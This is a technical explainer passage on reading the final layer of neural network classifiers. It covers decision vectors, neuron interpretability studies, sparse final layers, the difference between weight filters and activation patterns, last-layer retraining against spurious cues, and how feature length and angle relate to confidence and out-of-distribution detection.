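In *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019) instead explain a decision by the difference between h and the nearest point on the boundary between the two classes. They multiply each entry of this difference by the matching entry of the decision vector to get each feature's importance. In the toy example, the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 1.2), so the difference is (0.4, −0.2) and the importances are 0.8 and 0.2. Unit 2 now appears to support class 1, because its activation is lower than at the boundary.

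This version has a drawback that follows from the algebra. The difference between h and the nearest boundary point is always a multiple of u, so unit k's share of the lead is u_k²/|u|², whatever the input. For a given pair of classes, every image therefore gets the same ranking of units. The shares describe the pair of classes, and only the size of the lead depends on the image. They also change when a unit is rescaled:

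| Axes | Split measured from zero | Split measured from the nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 2 and −1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Unit 2 doubled, its weights halved | 2 and −1 | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| Axes rotated by 45° | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

For explaining one decision unit by unit, products measured from zero are the better default in a ReLU network.

### How far one unit has one meaning

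A well-defined list of units is useful only if people can understand the units. For years the prevailing view was that they mostly can't. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such a unit is first on the list for a photograph, we can't tell from its name which of the two it responded to.

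Some researchers responded by looking for better axes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, and researchers interpret those directions instead of the units.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to establish the older view, argues that polysemanticity in InceptionV1 came mostly from fixable design problems and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99–100% were after retraining with a modified architecture but the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately)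 have one main job and about another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a related language model more systematically. Most of the model's neurons had a single function or one whose effect on the model far outweighed that of the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders.

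Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output on a given input in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can therefore have several meanings across a dataset but still have one meaning in the decision being explained. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when the text is about either who wrote the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatically generated summary of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

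An explanation can be long even when each unit in it is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the loss within 2.9% of its usual value. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

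Most of this recent evidence concerns neurons inside language models, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. But a language model's feature vector h is a rescaled sum of the outputs of many layers, and no such nonlinearity acts on its entries. The case for reading those entries one by one is therefore weaker, and researchers more often split the lead by the component that produced it (see "Applying the reading to language models"). Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is more direct evidence for image classifiers that end in ReLU units, but it concerns one family of networks, and the person who trained them did most of the judging.

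### Carrying the explanation back to the image

The list of units doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered. We can easily recover this in many image networks, because they compute h as an average. Their last convolutional layer outputs d activations at each position of a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for ResNet50 at its usual image size, and h_k is the average of unit k over the grid. Zhuang and colleagues note that this averaging and the final layer together form a single linear map. We can therefore take the dot product with a class weight vector at each position before averaging. The resulting grid of scores is a class activation map.

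Suppose the toy's h = (1, 1) is the average of two positions, with activations (2, 0) on the left and (0, 2) on the right. If we divide each score by the number of positions, so that the scores add up to the logit, the map for class 1 is 3 on the left and 0 on the right, and the map for class 2 is 1 on each side. The decision vector gives 2 on the left and −1 on the right, which shows that the right side favours class 2, something we can't see from the class 1 map alone.

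The split by position doesn't depend on the axes, unlike the split by unit. Each score is a complete dot product, so the map doesn't change if we apply an invertible matrix to the activations at every position and compensate for it in the weights. However, an activation at one position can depend on a large part of the photograph, so a high score on the left doesn't prove that the pixels on the left caused it.

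To relate the decision to the pixels, we carry the decision vector back through the earlier layers. *Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) describes how this works in a ReLU network. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we hold this on/off pattern fixed, all the layers up to h reduce to one matrix and a constant. Multiplying the transpose of that matrix by the decision vector gives the gradient of the lead with respect to the image, which has one entry per pixel value.

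Suppose the toy's two units receive an "image" of two pixels, x_1 and x_2, through h_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2). The image (1, 0) gives h = (1, 1). Both units are on, so the lead of class 1 over class 2 is

2(x_1 − x_2) − (x_1 + x_2) = x_1 − 3x_2,

and the decision vector pulled back to the image is (1, −3). This vector supports two different readings. Multiplied by the pixel values, it attributes the whole lead of 1 to the first pixel, since the second is zero. As a measure of sensitivity, it makes the second pixel three times as important, and raising that pixel to 1/3 is enough to produce a tie. The vector is also valid only for the current on/off pattern. For the image (1, 1.5), unit 1 is off and the pulled-back vector is (−1, −1).

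In deep networks, small changes to the image alter the on/off pattern, and plain gradients often look like noise. Satkiewicz replaces the on/off values, during the backward pass only, with numbers between 0 and 1 that rise smoothly with the input to each ReLU, so weakly active units count for less. On ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, a few steps along the modified gradient added recognisable features of a chosen class to photographs of objects such as churches and golf balls. However, the modified vector is no longer the gradient of the lead. Satkiewicz hypothesises that it approximates a simpler linear model hidden in the network, but the evidence is mainly how the pictures look, and a clear picture can still misrepresent what the network used.

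Zhuang and colleagues avoid gradients for this step by building a network whose layers are invertible up to the final averaging. They find the nearest point on the boundary between the top two classes and run the network backwards to turn it into an image. On MNIST, where their network was over 99% accurate, moving an 8 towards its boundary with 3 made the left half of the 8 fade, and moving a 7 towards 2 made a line appear at the bottom. These changes explain a choice between two classes well, and they depend on the image, unlike the per-unit shares in feature space. However, the method needs an invertible network, and the ordinary dot product determines which boundary point is nearest.

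### Final layers with few weights

The long list of terms remains a problem. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, shorten it by refitting the final layer while keeping the earlier layers fixed. Their method, the elastic net, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ[(1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights)].

Penalising the sum of absolute weights drives many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. A ResNet50 on ImageNet could keep about 20 of its 2,048 units per class. The decision vector for two such classes has at most about 40 non-zero entries, fewer if the classes share units with equal weights. The decision vector is also the right vector to read here, because centring the class weight vectors would make most of the zeros non-zero.

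Their comparison also tests whether a short list from an ordinary, dense layer would have been good enough. They measured accuracy with all units, with only the ten that have the largest weights, and with all except those ten:

| Final layer | All units | Ten with the largest weights | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

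In the dense layer, the ten largest weights are neither sufficient nor necessary for the decision, so an explanation based on them misses much of what the layer uses. The sparse layer's decision depends almost entirely on its ten largest weights, but the layer is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the dense one.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the network's behaviour. They showed online annotators pictures representing five randomly chosen units that the layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class name. The annotators had to choose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Over about 1,000 tasks per layer, they were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Five units are a quarter of what the sparse layer uses for a typical class and a tiny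 part of what the dense layer uses, so the difference may be due more to the number of units each layer uses than to how easy each unit is to understand. In a separate task, though, annotators could identify the pattern that activates a unit in 20% more cases for the sparse layer, which suggests that its units are also somewhat easier to understand.

Later work has cut the list further. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports higher accuracy than Wong and colleagues' method at the same sparsity on most of its comparisons. On ImageNet, it reports 75.7% accuracy with 0.24% of the weights, or about five per class for a layer with 2,048 units. But using fewer weights can make a classifier fragile. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) found that a sparse layer over automatically discovered concepts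 relied too heavily on a single one. Switching off concepts at random during training made the layer rely on more of them.

*QPM* (2025) goes further and gives every class the same number of units, typically five, each with a weight of 1. Decision vectors then contain only 1, 0 and −1, and shared units cancel. The Rottweiler and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog share two of their five units, so a decision between them depends on the other three units of each breed. The breed whose three activations have the larger sum gets the higher score.

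Even a list this short can contain units with several meanings. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with 50 units on a mixture of bird species and car models, and many units were used for both birds and cars. Some mixing is hard to avoid when so few units are shared among so many classes. On ImageNet, a unit in this kind of network is used for 100 classes on average. The result is therefore only weak evidence about ordinary layers with thousands of units.

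Norrenbrock and colleagues split each unit into separate concepts by grouping images according to which earlier ReLUs were on. This separated birds from cars perfectly in every unit that the network had used for both. On ImageNet, it also cut the network's lists of candidate classes to 66% of their previous length while still including the right class 88% of the time. But for a single decision, the method chooses which of a unit's concepts is present by checking which class has the highest logit. The concept it names therefore depends partly on the prediction, and can't serve as independent evidence for why the network made that prediction.

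### Testing the explanation by changing things

If an explanation names the units behind a decision, changing those units should change the decision. In the toy example, setting unit 1 to zero changes the lead from 1 to −1, so class 2 wins. Setting unit 2 to zero raises the lead to 2. Wong and colleagues found that, for over 30% of the sparse network's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single unit to zero corrected the prediction.

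In the final layer, this test confirms only the arithmetic. Setting unit k to zero reduces the lead by exactly u_k h_k, so the rival overtakes the winner whenever that product is larger than the lead. A third class may then win, so it helps to recompute all the logits. The test doesn't show that we have interpreted the unit correctly, and the altered h may be one that no photograph would produce.

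Interventions are more informative in earlier layers, where there is no decision vector to read off. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) estimates a direction from one class to another by pairing activations from either side of the boundary between them and finding the direction most similar to the differences between paired activations. It then tests whether a small step in this direction raises the logit of the target class and lowers that of the other. In a small MNIST network, these directions almost always did this more strongly than directions from a linear classifier trained to separate the two classes. No estimate is needed in the penultimate layer, because a step v changes the lead by u·v, and the lead rises fastest along the decision vector u.

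Wong and colleagues first checked whether the patterns they held responsible for mistakes were visible to people. Annotators saw a picture representing the top unit for the wrongly predicted class and judged that it matched the misclassified photograph in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen unit. Testing the interpretation of a unit also requires changing the input, which the researchers did by adding patterns that annotators had named to photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". Some of these edits also fooled the dense network.

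With text, they could count how often a change of wording changed the classification. In film reviews, they replaced a positive word with a negative one associated with the same unit, which reversed the sparse network's classification 73% of the time, against 52% for the dense one. They also studied a classifier of toxic comments that other researchers had trained to remove a bias against identity groups. The units of the sparse layer suggested that words for such groups now counted as evidence against toxicity. When "christianity" was appended to toxic comments, the sparse network classified 74% of them as non-toxic. The original dense network did so for 62%, although its own weights had shown little sign of the problem.

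## Comparing a class weight vector with the direction of the class's data

The class weight vector w_c for the class "elephant" and the feature vector of an elephant photograph both have one number per unit, but the units with large weights may not be the ones that elephants activate. When units share noise, a unit can have a large weight even if it responds to elephants no more than to anything else.

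### A large weight without class information

In an example with two classes, A and B, and two units, unit 1 outputs s + d, where s is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and d is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Unit 2 outputs only d. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only along (1, 0). A classifier that reads only unit 1 is right 69% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves s, so a classifier with the decision vector (1, −1) is always right. That vector is 45° away from (1, 0) and gives the two units weights of equal size, although unit 2's output alone carries no information about the class.

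The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013). In their version, the units are channels of a brain recording and the shared noise might be a heartbeat. They call the direction that extracts a signal a filter, and the direction along which the signal moves the data an activation pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the activation pattern is (1, 0). They warn that a surgeon who took classifier weights for a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place. One can conclude from non-zero weights on both channels only that at least one of them contains the signal.

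The uninformative unit can get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two units has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are then proportional to (1, 2), which is 63° from the pattern. Unit 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and unit 2 has almost none, but the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92. The sign of a weight can be as misleading as its size, since unit 2 has a positive weight here but the same average in both classes.

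### Recovering the pattern from the weights

For a single score w·h, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors. Entry k of Σw is the covariance between unit k and the score, so the formula asks how much each unit actually varies with the score. In the first example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the denominator is 1, so the formula returns the pattern (1, 0).

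For several scores at once, Haufe and colleagues' formula becomes, in the notation used here,

A = ΣWᵀS⁻¹,

where S is the covariance matrix of the scores and the columns of A are the patterns. Centred logits always add up to zero, so their S has no inverse. It is simpler to take one decision vector w_i − w_j at a time and compute Σ from inputs of classes i and j only.

The filter and the pattern are parallel exactly when Σw is a multiple of w. This holds, for example, when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If they are uncorrelated but have different variances, each entry of the filter still has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the pattern, but the relative sizes differ.

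Doubling a unit's activations and halving its weights leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doubles the unit's entry in the pattern and halves its entry in the filter. Doing this to unit 2 in the first example changes the filter to (1, −0.5) and leaves the pattern at (1, 0), so the angle between them shrinks from 45° to 27°. The angle therefore depends on the choice of inner product, like the earlier angles. However, rescaling individual units cannot remove the mismatch at unit 2, which has a non-zero weight and a zero in the pattern.

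### How much the difference matters in image networks

Much of the evidence from real networks concerns concepts, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph, rather than classes. Researchers often look for a concept's direction by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, then using the classifier's weight vector, which is a filter. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared such filters with patterns. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

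They used three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, and generated synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, they defined the true direction as the change in activations when the concept is added. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the filter did, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

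The first part of that result is almost guaranteed, because a difference of averages estimates the same average change that defines the true direction. Pahde and colleagues ran a more informative test of whether the choice matters when someone uses the direction to repair a network. They trained networks that learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp's direction. The table gives the networks' accuracy on test images that all had a timestamp. The filter comes from logistic regression, which did at least as well as the other three kinds of linear classifier in each network.

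| Network | No correction | Correction with the filter | Correction with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

Correcting with the pattern gave much higher accuracy than correcting with the filter in VGG16, but only 1 to 5 percentage points higher in the other networks. For the band-aids that appear in some of the original photographs, the two corrections gave almost the same accuracy. Confusing a filter with a pattern can therefore be serious or harmless, depending on the network and the concept.

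The pattern is the right vector for this penalty because a concept affects a decision by moving h. If adding the concept moves h by a, the lead of class i over class j changes by (w_i − w_j)·a. In the first example, the noise moves the data along (1, 1). The dot product of (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero, so the noise doesn't affect the decision, even though a unit that carries only noise has a large weight. The dot product of the network's filter and the concept's pattern measures the concept's influence. Using the concept's filter instead of its pattern can give a non-zero result when the true influence is zero, as Pahde and colleagues showed with the same two vectors.

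In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) estimate both the filter, which they call a decoding direction, and the pattern, which they call an encoding direction, without labelled concepts. Their method finds decoding directions by grouping activations that point the same way, then estimates the matching encoding directions. It also uses the network's weights, by aligning the region where the network's class prediction is uncertain with the region where the concept detectors' predictions are uncertain.

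On synthetic data with known pairs, the method recovered them where earlier methods failed. The evidence from real networks is less direct because the true pairs are unknown. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested four families of image networks and checked the encoding directions with generated inputs that strongly activate a chosen direction. The decoding directions often matched recognisable concepts better than those from other unsupervised methods. In three of four cases, they also improved on the group's earlier method, by up to 22.56% on interpretability measures.

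The gap between filter and pattern may well be smaller for classes than for concepts. A concept filter is fitted to fixed features, but a class weight vector is trained together with the features, so the earlier layers can learn to remove the shared noise. If unit 1 in the first example output only s, the weights (1, 0) would be enough, and the filter and the pattern would coincide. In networks trained for long enough, class weight vectors and class means do tend to align (see "Measuring whether the classes form a regular simplex").

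### The case for weights as prototypes

Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, treated each class weight vector as a prototype and modelled the feature vectors of a class from W alone, without any data. They divide each feature vector by its length, which turns it into a point on a sphere of radius 1. They then assume that the points of class c follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart on a sphere of a round bell curve. Its density at a point x is

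C(κ) exp(κ μ·x),

where μ is the direction at the centre, κ says how tightly the points cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. For class c, they set μ to the direction of w_c and κ to |w_c| |h|.

Bayes' rule, applied to the prototype model, gives exactly the softmax probabilities if all classes are equally common, all class weight vectors have the same length, all feature vectors have the same length and there are no biases. Under these conditions, the model is consistent with the classifier.

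Many other models of the data are also consistent with the same classifier, because softmax depends only on the ratios between the class densities. Multiplying every class's density by the same function g(h) leaves those ratios unchanged, so a density proportional to g(h) exp(w_c·h) fits the classifier for any g, provided the biases absorb the normalising constants. If g does not depend on the direction of h, the features of class c centre on the direction of w_c, as Seo and colleagues assume. If g is a zero-mean Gaussian with covariance Σ, they centre on Σw_c, which is parallel to Haufe and colleagues' pattern. Determining which is closer to the truth requires the data as well as W. Adding the same vector to every class weight vector also moves all the supposed centres without changing any prediction.

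Seo and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with only two units in its penultimate layer, and the directions of its feature vectors gathered around the class weight vectors during training. They also took nine networks trained on ImageNet and set the lengths of all feature vectors and class weight vectors to 1. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points, with the smallest loss in the largest ResNeXt (79.3% to 78.9%). This shows that the directions of the weight vectors are enough for nearly all decisions. It doesn't show that the data of class c lie along w_c, because a weight vector that acts only as a filter also has a direction.

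Their transfer experiments say more about what W contains. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Normally the teacher has to process every training image. Seo and colleagues instead sampled artificial feature vectors around each w_c, passed them through the teacher's final layer and averaged the resulting probabilities. This gives one list of probabilities per class, which records the classes that the teacher is likely to confuse with it. The student then learned from these lists along with its own images, which in some runs were distorted versions of the ones the teacher had seen. The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were:

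| Student's images | Labels only | Standard distillation | Distillation from W alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Strong changes in brightness, contrast and saturation | 71.5% | 51.4% | 72.5% |
| A quarter of the resolution | 49.0% | 20.3% | 49.7% |

Standard distillation was better on the original images but failed badly when the teacher processed distorted ones. The lists computed from W, which use no images, helped by about one percentage point throughout. Some of that gain may come from replacing hard labels with softer ones, which can help a network by itself. The experiment has no control with labels softened equally towards all other classes. The same model also brought small improvements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when used as a starting distribution for image generators.

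Together these results make it plausible that W contains some useful information about how the classes relate to one another. They are weaker evidence that w_c shows where the data of class c lie.

### Refitting the weights while the features stay fixed

A network's features can also contain information that its class weight vectors use badly. This is common with spurious cues, which predict the class in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

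Their ResNet50 correctly classified only 73.8% of the images in the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. The same change raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained only on matching backgrounds from 38.4% to 94%. The features evidently described the birds well, even though the decisions relied on the background.

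So they replaced the final layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which all groups were equally common, and left the earlier layers unchanged. The table shows the effect on four datasets, two of images and two of text. The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset and spurious cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
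|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxicity: mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A toy version shows why the average falls. Let unit 1 output 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let unit 2 output 1 for water and −1 for land, without noise, and let the background match the bird in 95% of the images. The decision vector with the lowest cross-entropy is (2, 2.94), where 2.94 is the logarithm of the 19 to 1 odds that the background matches. It classifies 96% of all images correctly, but only 32% of those with the wrong background. Refitting it on data where half the backgrounds match gives (2, 0), which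 is right for 84% of images whether or not the background matches. The original weights are the best for the training data, and are a problem only if the classifier is used on data where the background matches less often.

The difference between the class means also changes in this toy example. It is (2, 1.8) in the training data, because most waterbirds appear with water, and (2, 0) in the balanced data. A pattern therefore describes a particular dataset, including its spurious cues. It doesn't show what a classifier uses. The balanced images have the same class means under the old and new classifiers, although only the old one relies on the background.

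Refitting W can't add information that the features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the class perfectly in training, a refitted final layer could not identify the vehicle well from the network's features, but it could when the digit predicted the class correctly 99% of the time. They also refitted the final layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape. When shape and texture disagreed, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from scratch on such pictures.

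Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can raise the accuracy of the worst group, but the refitted classifier remains susceptible to spurious cues. "Sufficient" in the original title is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it remains true that a large part of a network's reliance on a spurious cue can lie in W.

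### Measuring the gap in a trained network

Before reading w_c as a picture of its class, it is worth measuring how close the two are:

1. Run labelled held-out inputs through the network and average the feature vectors of each class.
2. Centre the class weight vectors and, in the same way, the K class means.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each centred w_c and the centred mean of its class.

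In the first example, the centred class weight vectors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the centred class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the cosine is 0.71 for both classes. In the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet50's final layer, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 there would be far above chance, but w_c would still be a poor guide to the direction of the class's data.

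The inputs should be held out because a network can fit its training examples more closely than new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the final layer on reused training data worked clearly worse than refitting it on held-out data, which suggests that the features of the two differ in ways that affect this comparison. Sampling error in the mean feature vector also lowers its cosine with the class weight vector, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class to average. Comparing the means of two halves of a class's images shows how large this effect is.

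If the cosine is low, the next step is to multiply each centred w_c by the average within-class covariance matrix of the feature vectors and compare the result with the centred class mean. In the first example, every entry of that matrix is 4, apart from the variation that the filter removes entirely, and the product is zero. That example therefore needs the full covariance matrix, which gives a cosine of 1.

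 In Haufe and colleagues' other example, the within-class matrix turns (1, 2) into (0.42, 0), which raises the cosine from 0.45 to 1.

A large rise of this kind in the cosine means that w_c differs from the class mean mainly because it cancels shared noise. The class mean then better describes the class, but w_c is still the right vector for explaining decisions. If the cosine stays low, the classifier may not use some of the differences between the classes, or its weights may suit a different mix of data from the held-out inputs, as they did for the birds on unusual backgrounds.

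## Separating length from angle to judge confidence and unfamiliar inputs

In a classifier without biases, whose logits are |w_c| |h| cos θ_c, the length of h affects the confidence of the prediction but not the predicted class. Many methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data also rely on this length, with mixed success.

### How length and direction set the confidence

Beggas separates length from direction by writing the log odds as

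log(p_i/p_j) = |h| (w_i − w_j)·(h/|h|).

The direction, h/|h|, fixes the ranking of the classes, and |h| multiplies all the log odds by the same number.

Entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c, measures how widely the probability is spread. With three classes it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3, about 1.10, when all are equal. If h gets longer without turning, the entropy changes at the rate

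−|h| × (variance of w_c·h/|h| across the classes, weighted by their current probabilities).

A variance is never negative, so the entropy falls as the feature vector gets longer in a fixed direction, unless all the classes tie. In the toy classifier, the feature vectors (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (2, 2) give entropies of 0.83, 0.61 and 0.37.

Entropy can fall without the prediction getting better. All three feature vectors lie in the cone of class 1, so the classifier predicts class 1 for each. If the right answer is class 2, doubling (1, 1) raises the cross-entropy from 1.32 to 2.13, because the longer vector makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class.

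Length also can't be used to compare confidence between inputs without considering their directions. The feature vector (1, 0) has length 1 and gives class 1 a probability of 0.87. The vector (3, 5.5) is more than six times as long but lies close to the boundary with class 2, and its top probability is only 0.62. On that boundary, lengthening the vector can't raise the probability of either class above one half.

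Dividing h by a number T has the same effect as temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by T after training. Park and colleagues found that some training methods also shorten h. These methods use soft labels, which give some of the target probability to classes other than the main one. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, label smoothing, which spreads a small share of the probability over all classes, cut the average length of h from about 28 to 13 and the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.074 to 0.042. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, cut the length to about 9 but raised the calibration error to 0.169.

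Park and colleagues' results include nine comparisons between a network and a version with more soft-label training. The features were shorter in all nine, but the calibration error fell in only four. They note that some of these networks became underconfident. Shortening the features can thus overcorrect, and feature length alone doesn't show whether the confidence is right.

### Testing whether angle alone decides the class

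As the toy classifier showed, the length of a class weight vector can change the ranking. A long w_c raises the logit for feature vectors within 90° of it and lowers it for those beyond. To find out how much this matters in a given network:

1. Run held-out inputs through the network and record each predicted class.
2. Drop the biases, predict again and count the changes.
3. Replace each logit with the cosine between w_c and h, predict again and count the changes from step 1.

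Since |h| is the same for every class, step 3 differs from step 2 only in dividing each logit by |w_c|. Comparing the two counts therefore separates the effect of the biases from that of the weight lengths.

In the toy classifier, step 3 would change 14% of the predictions if all directions of h were equally common. Centring the class weight vectors would lower this to 9%, so anyone reporting the result should say whether the vectors were centred.

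Counting changed predictions is also better than measuring the loss of accuracy. If 4% of predictions change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point, though 7% of predictions changed. The drops of 0.4 to 2.7 points that Seo and colleagues found after setting all lengths to 1 are therefore lower limits on the share of changed predictions. Biases probably explain few of these changes, since removing biases changed few predictions in the networks that Park and colleagues tested. In language models, the lengths of the unembeddings can be related to how common each token is (see "Applying the reading to language models").

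Passing this test shows that angles are enough to choose the class, but they may not be enough to judge confidence. Across 14 ImageNet networks, the correlation between confidence and the cosine of h with the weight vector was only 0.29 to 0.57. When Park and colleagues replaced the weight vector with the class mean, the correlation rose in every network, to between 0.52 and 0.67.

### Why softmax confidence partly works on unfamiliar inputs

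A classifier has to choose one of its K classes even for a photograph that shows none of them. In practice, confidence works moderately well for spotting such inputs, even though a long enough h gives high confidence in almost any direction. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, tries to explain why.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. According to the paper, softmax confidence gets 75% to 99%, depending on the dataset and network, and methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically add 1 to 5 percentage points.

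The arrangement of the class weight vectors is part of the explanation. Pearce and colleagues found that the classes had weight vectors of similar length and small biases, and that pairs of these vectors had cosines close to −1/(K−1), the value for a regular simplex. With many classes, related ones such as dog breeds had somewhat higher cosines. An even spread leaves more room between the classes for low-confidence feature vectors.

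In one test, small networks were trained on three kinds of handwritten digit, with the class weight vectors either frozen in different arrangements or trained as usual. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate on digits, but only those with weights frozen in a regular simplex or trained as usual had a high AUROC for distinguishing digits from unfamiliar pictures of clothing.

The rest of the explanation concerns the earlier layers, which learn to pick out features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image has few of these, so h tends to be shorter. Those it does have seldom occur in the usual combinations, so h also tends to make a larger angle with the nearest class weight vector. Pearce and colleagues combine both effects in a rough formula for the highest probability:

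1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|h| (1/(K − 1) + max cos θ_c))).

This calculation assumes that the class weight vectors have length 1 and form a regular simplex, and that the feature vector h has a cosine of −1/(K−1) with every class vector except the nearest, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, if h has length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 with the nearest class vector, the softmax confidence is 0.9996. Halving the length or lowering the cosine to 0.4 reduces confidence to about 0.95, and doing both reduces it to 0.59. Confidence therefore drops clearly only when h is both short and badly aligned, or when either its length or its largest cosine falls a lot.

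They also investigated why confidence fails by training ResNet18 networks on each of five image datasets and using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of the softmax probabilities reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, while an estimate of the density of the training features in feature space reached 92.6%. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, meaning that unfamiliar inputs get almost the same h as familiar ones, though some of that gap could be error in the density estimate.

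Both scores were above 99% for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but those tests involved easy distinctions, such as telling satellite images from pets.

### Detectors built on lengths, angles and subspaces

Other detectors use the final layer's geometry more directly. Each computes a score and rejects the input as unfamiliar if the score is too low. The formulas for ViM, NECO and fDBD below follow the supplement to *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*.

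- **Feature length:** |h|, or the sum of the absolute activations.
- **Largest cosine:** the highest cos(w_c, h) over all classes.
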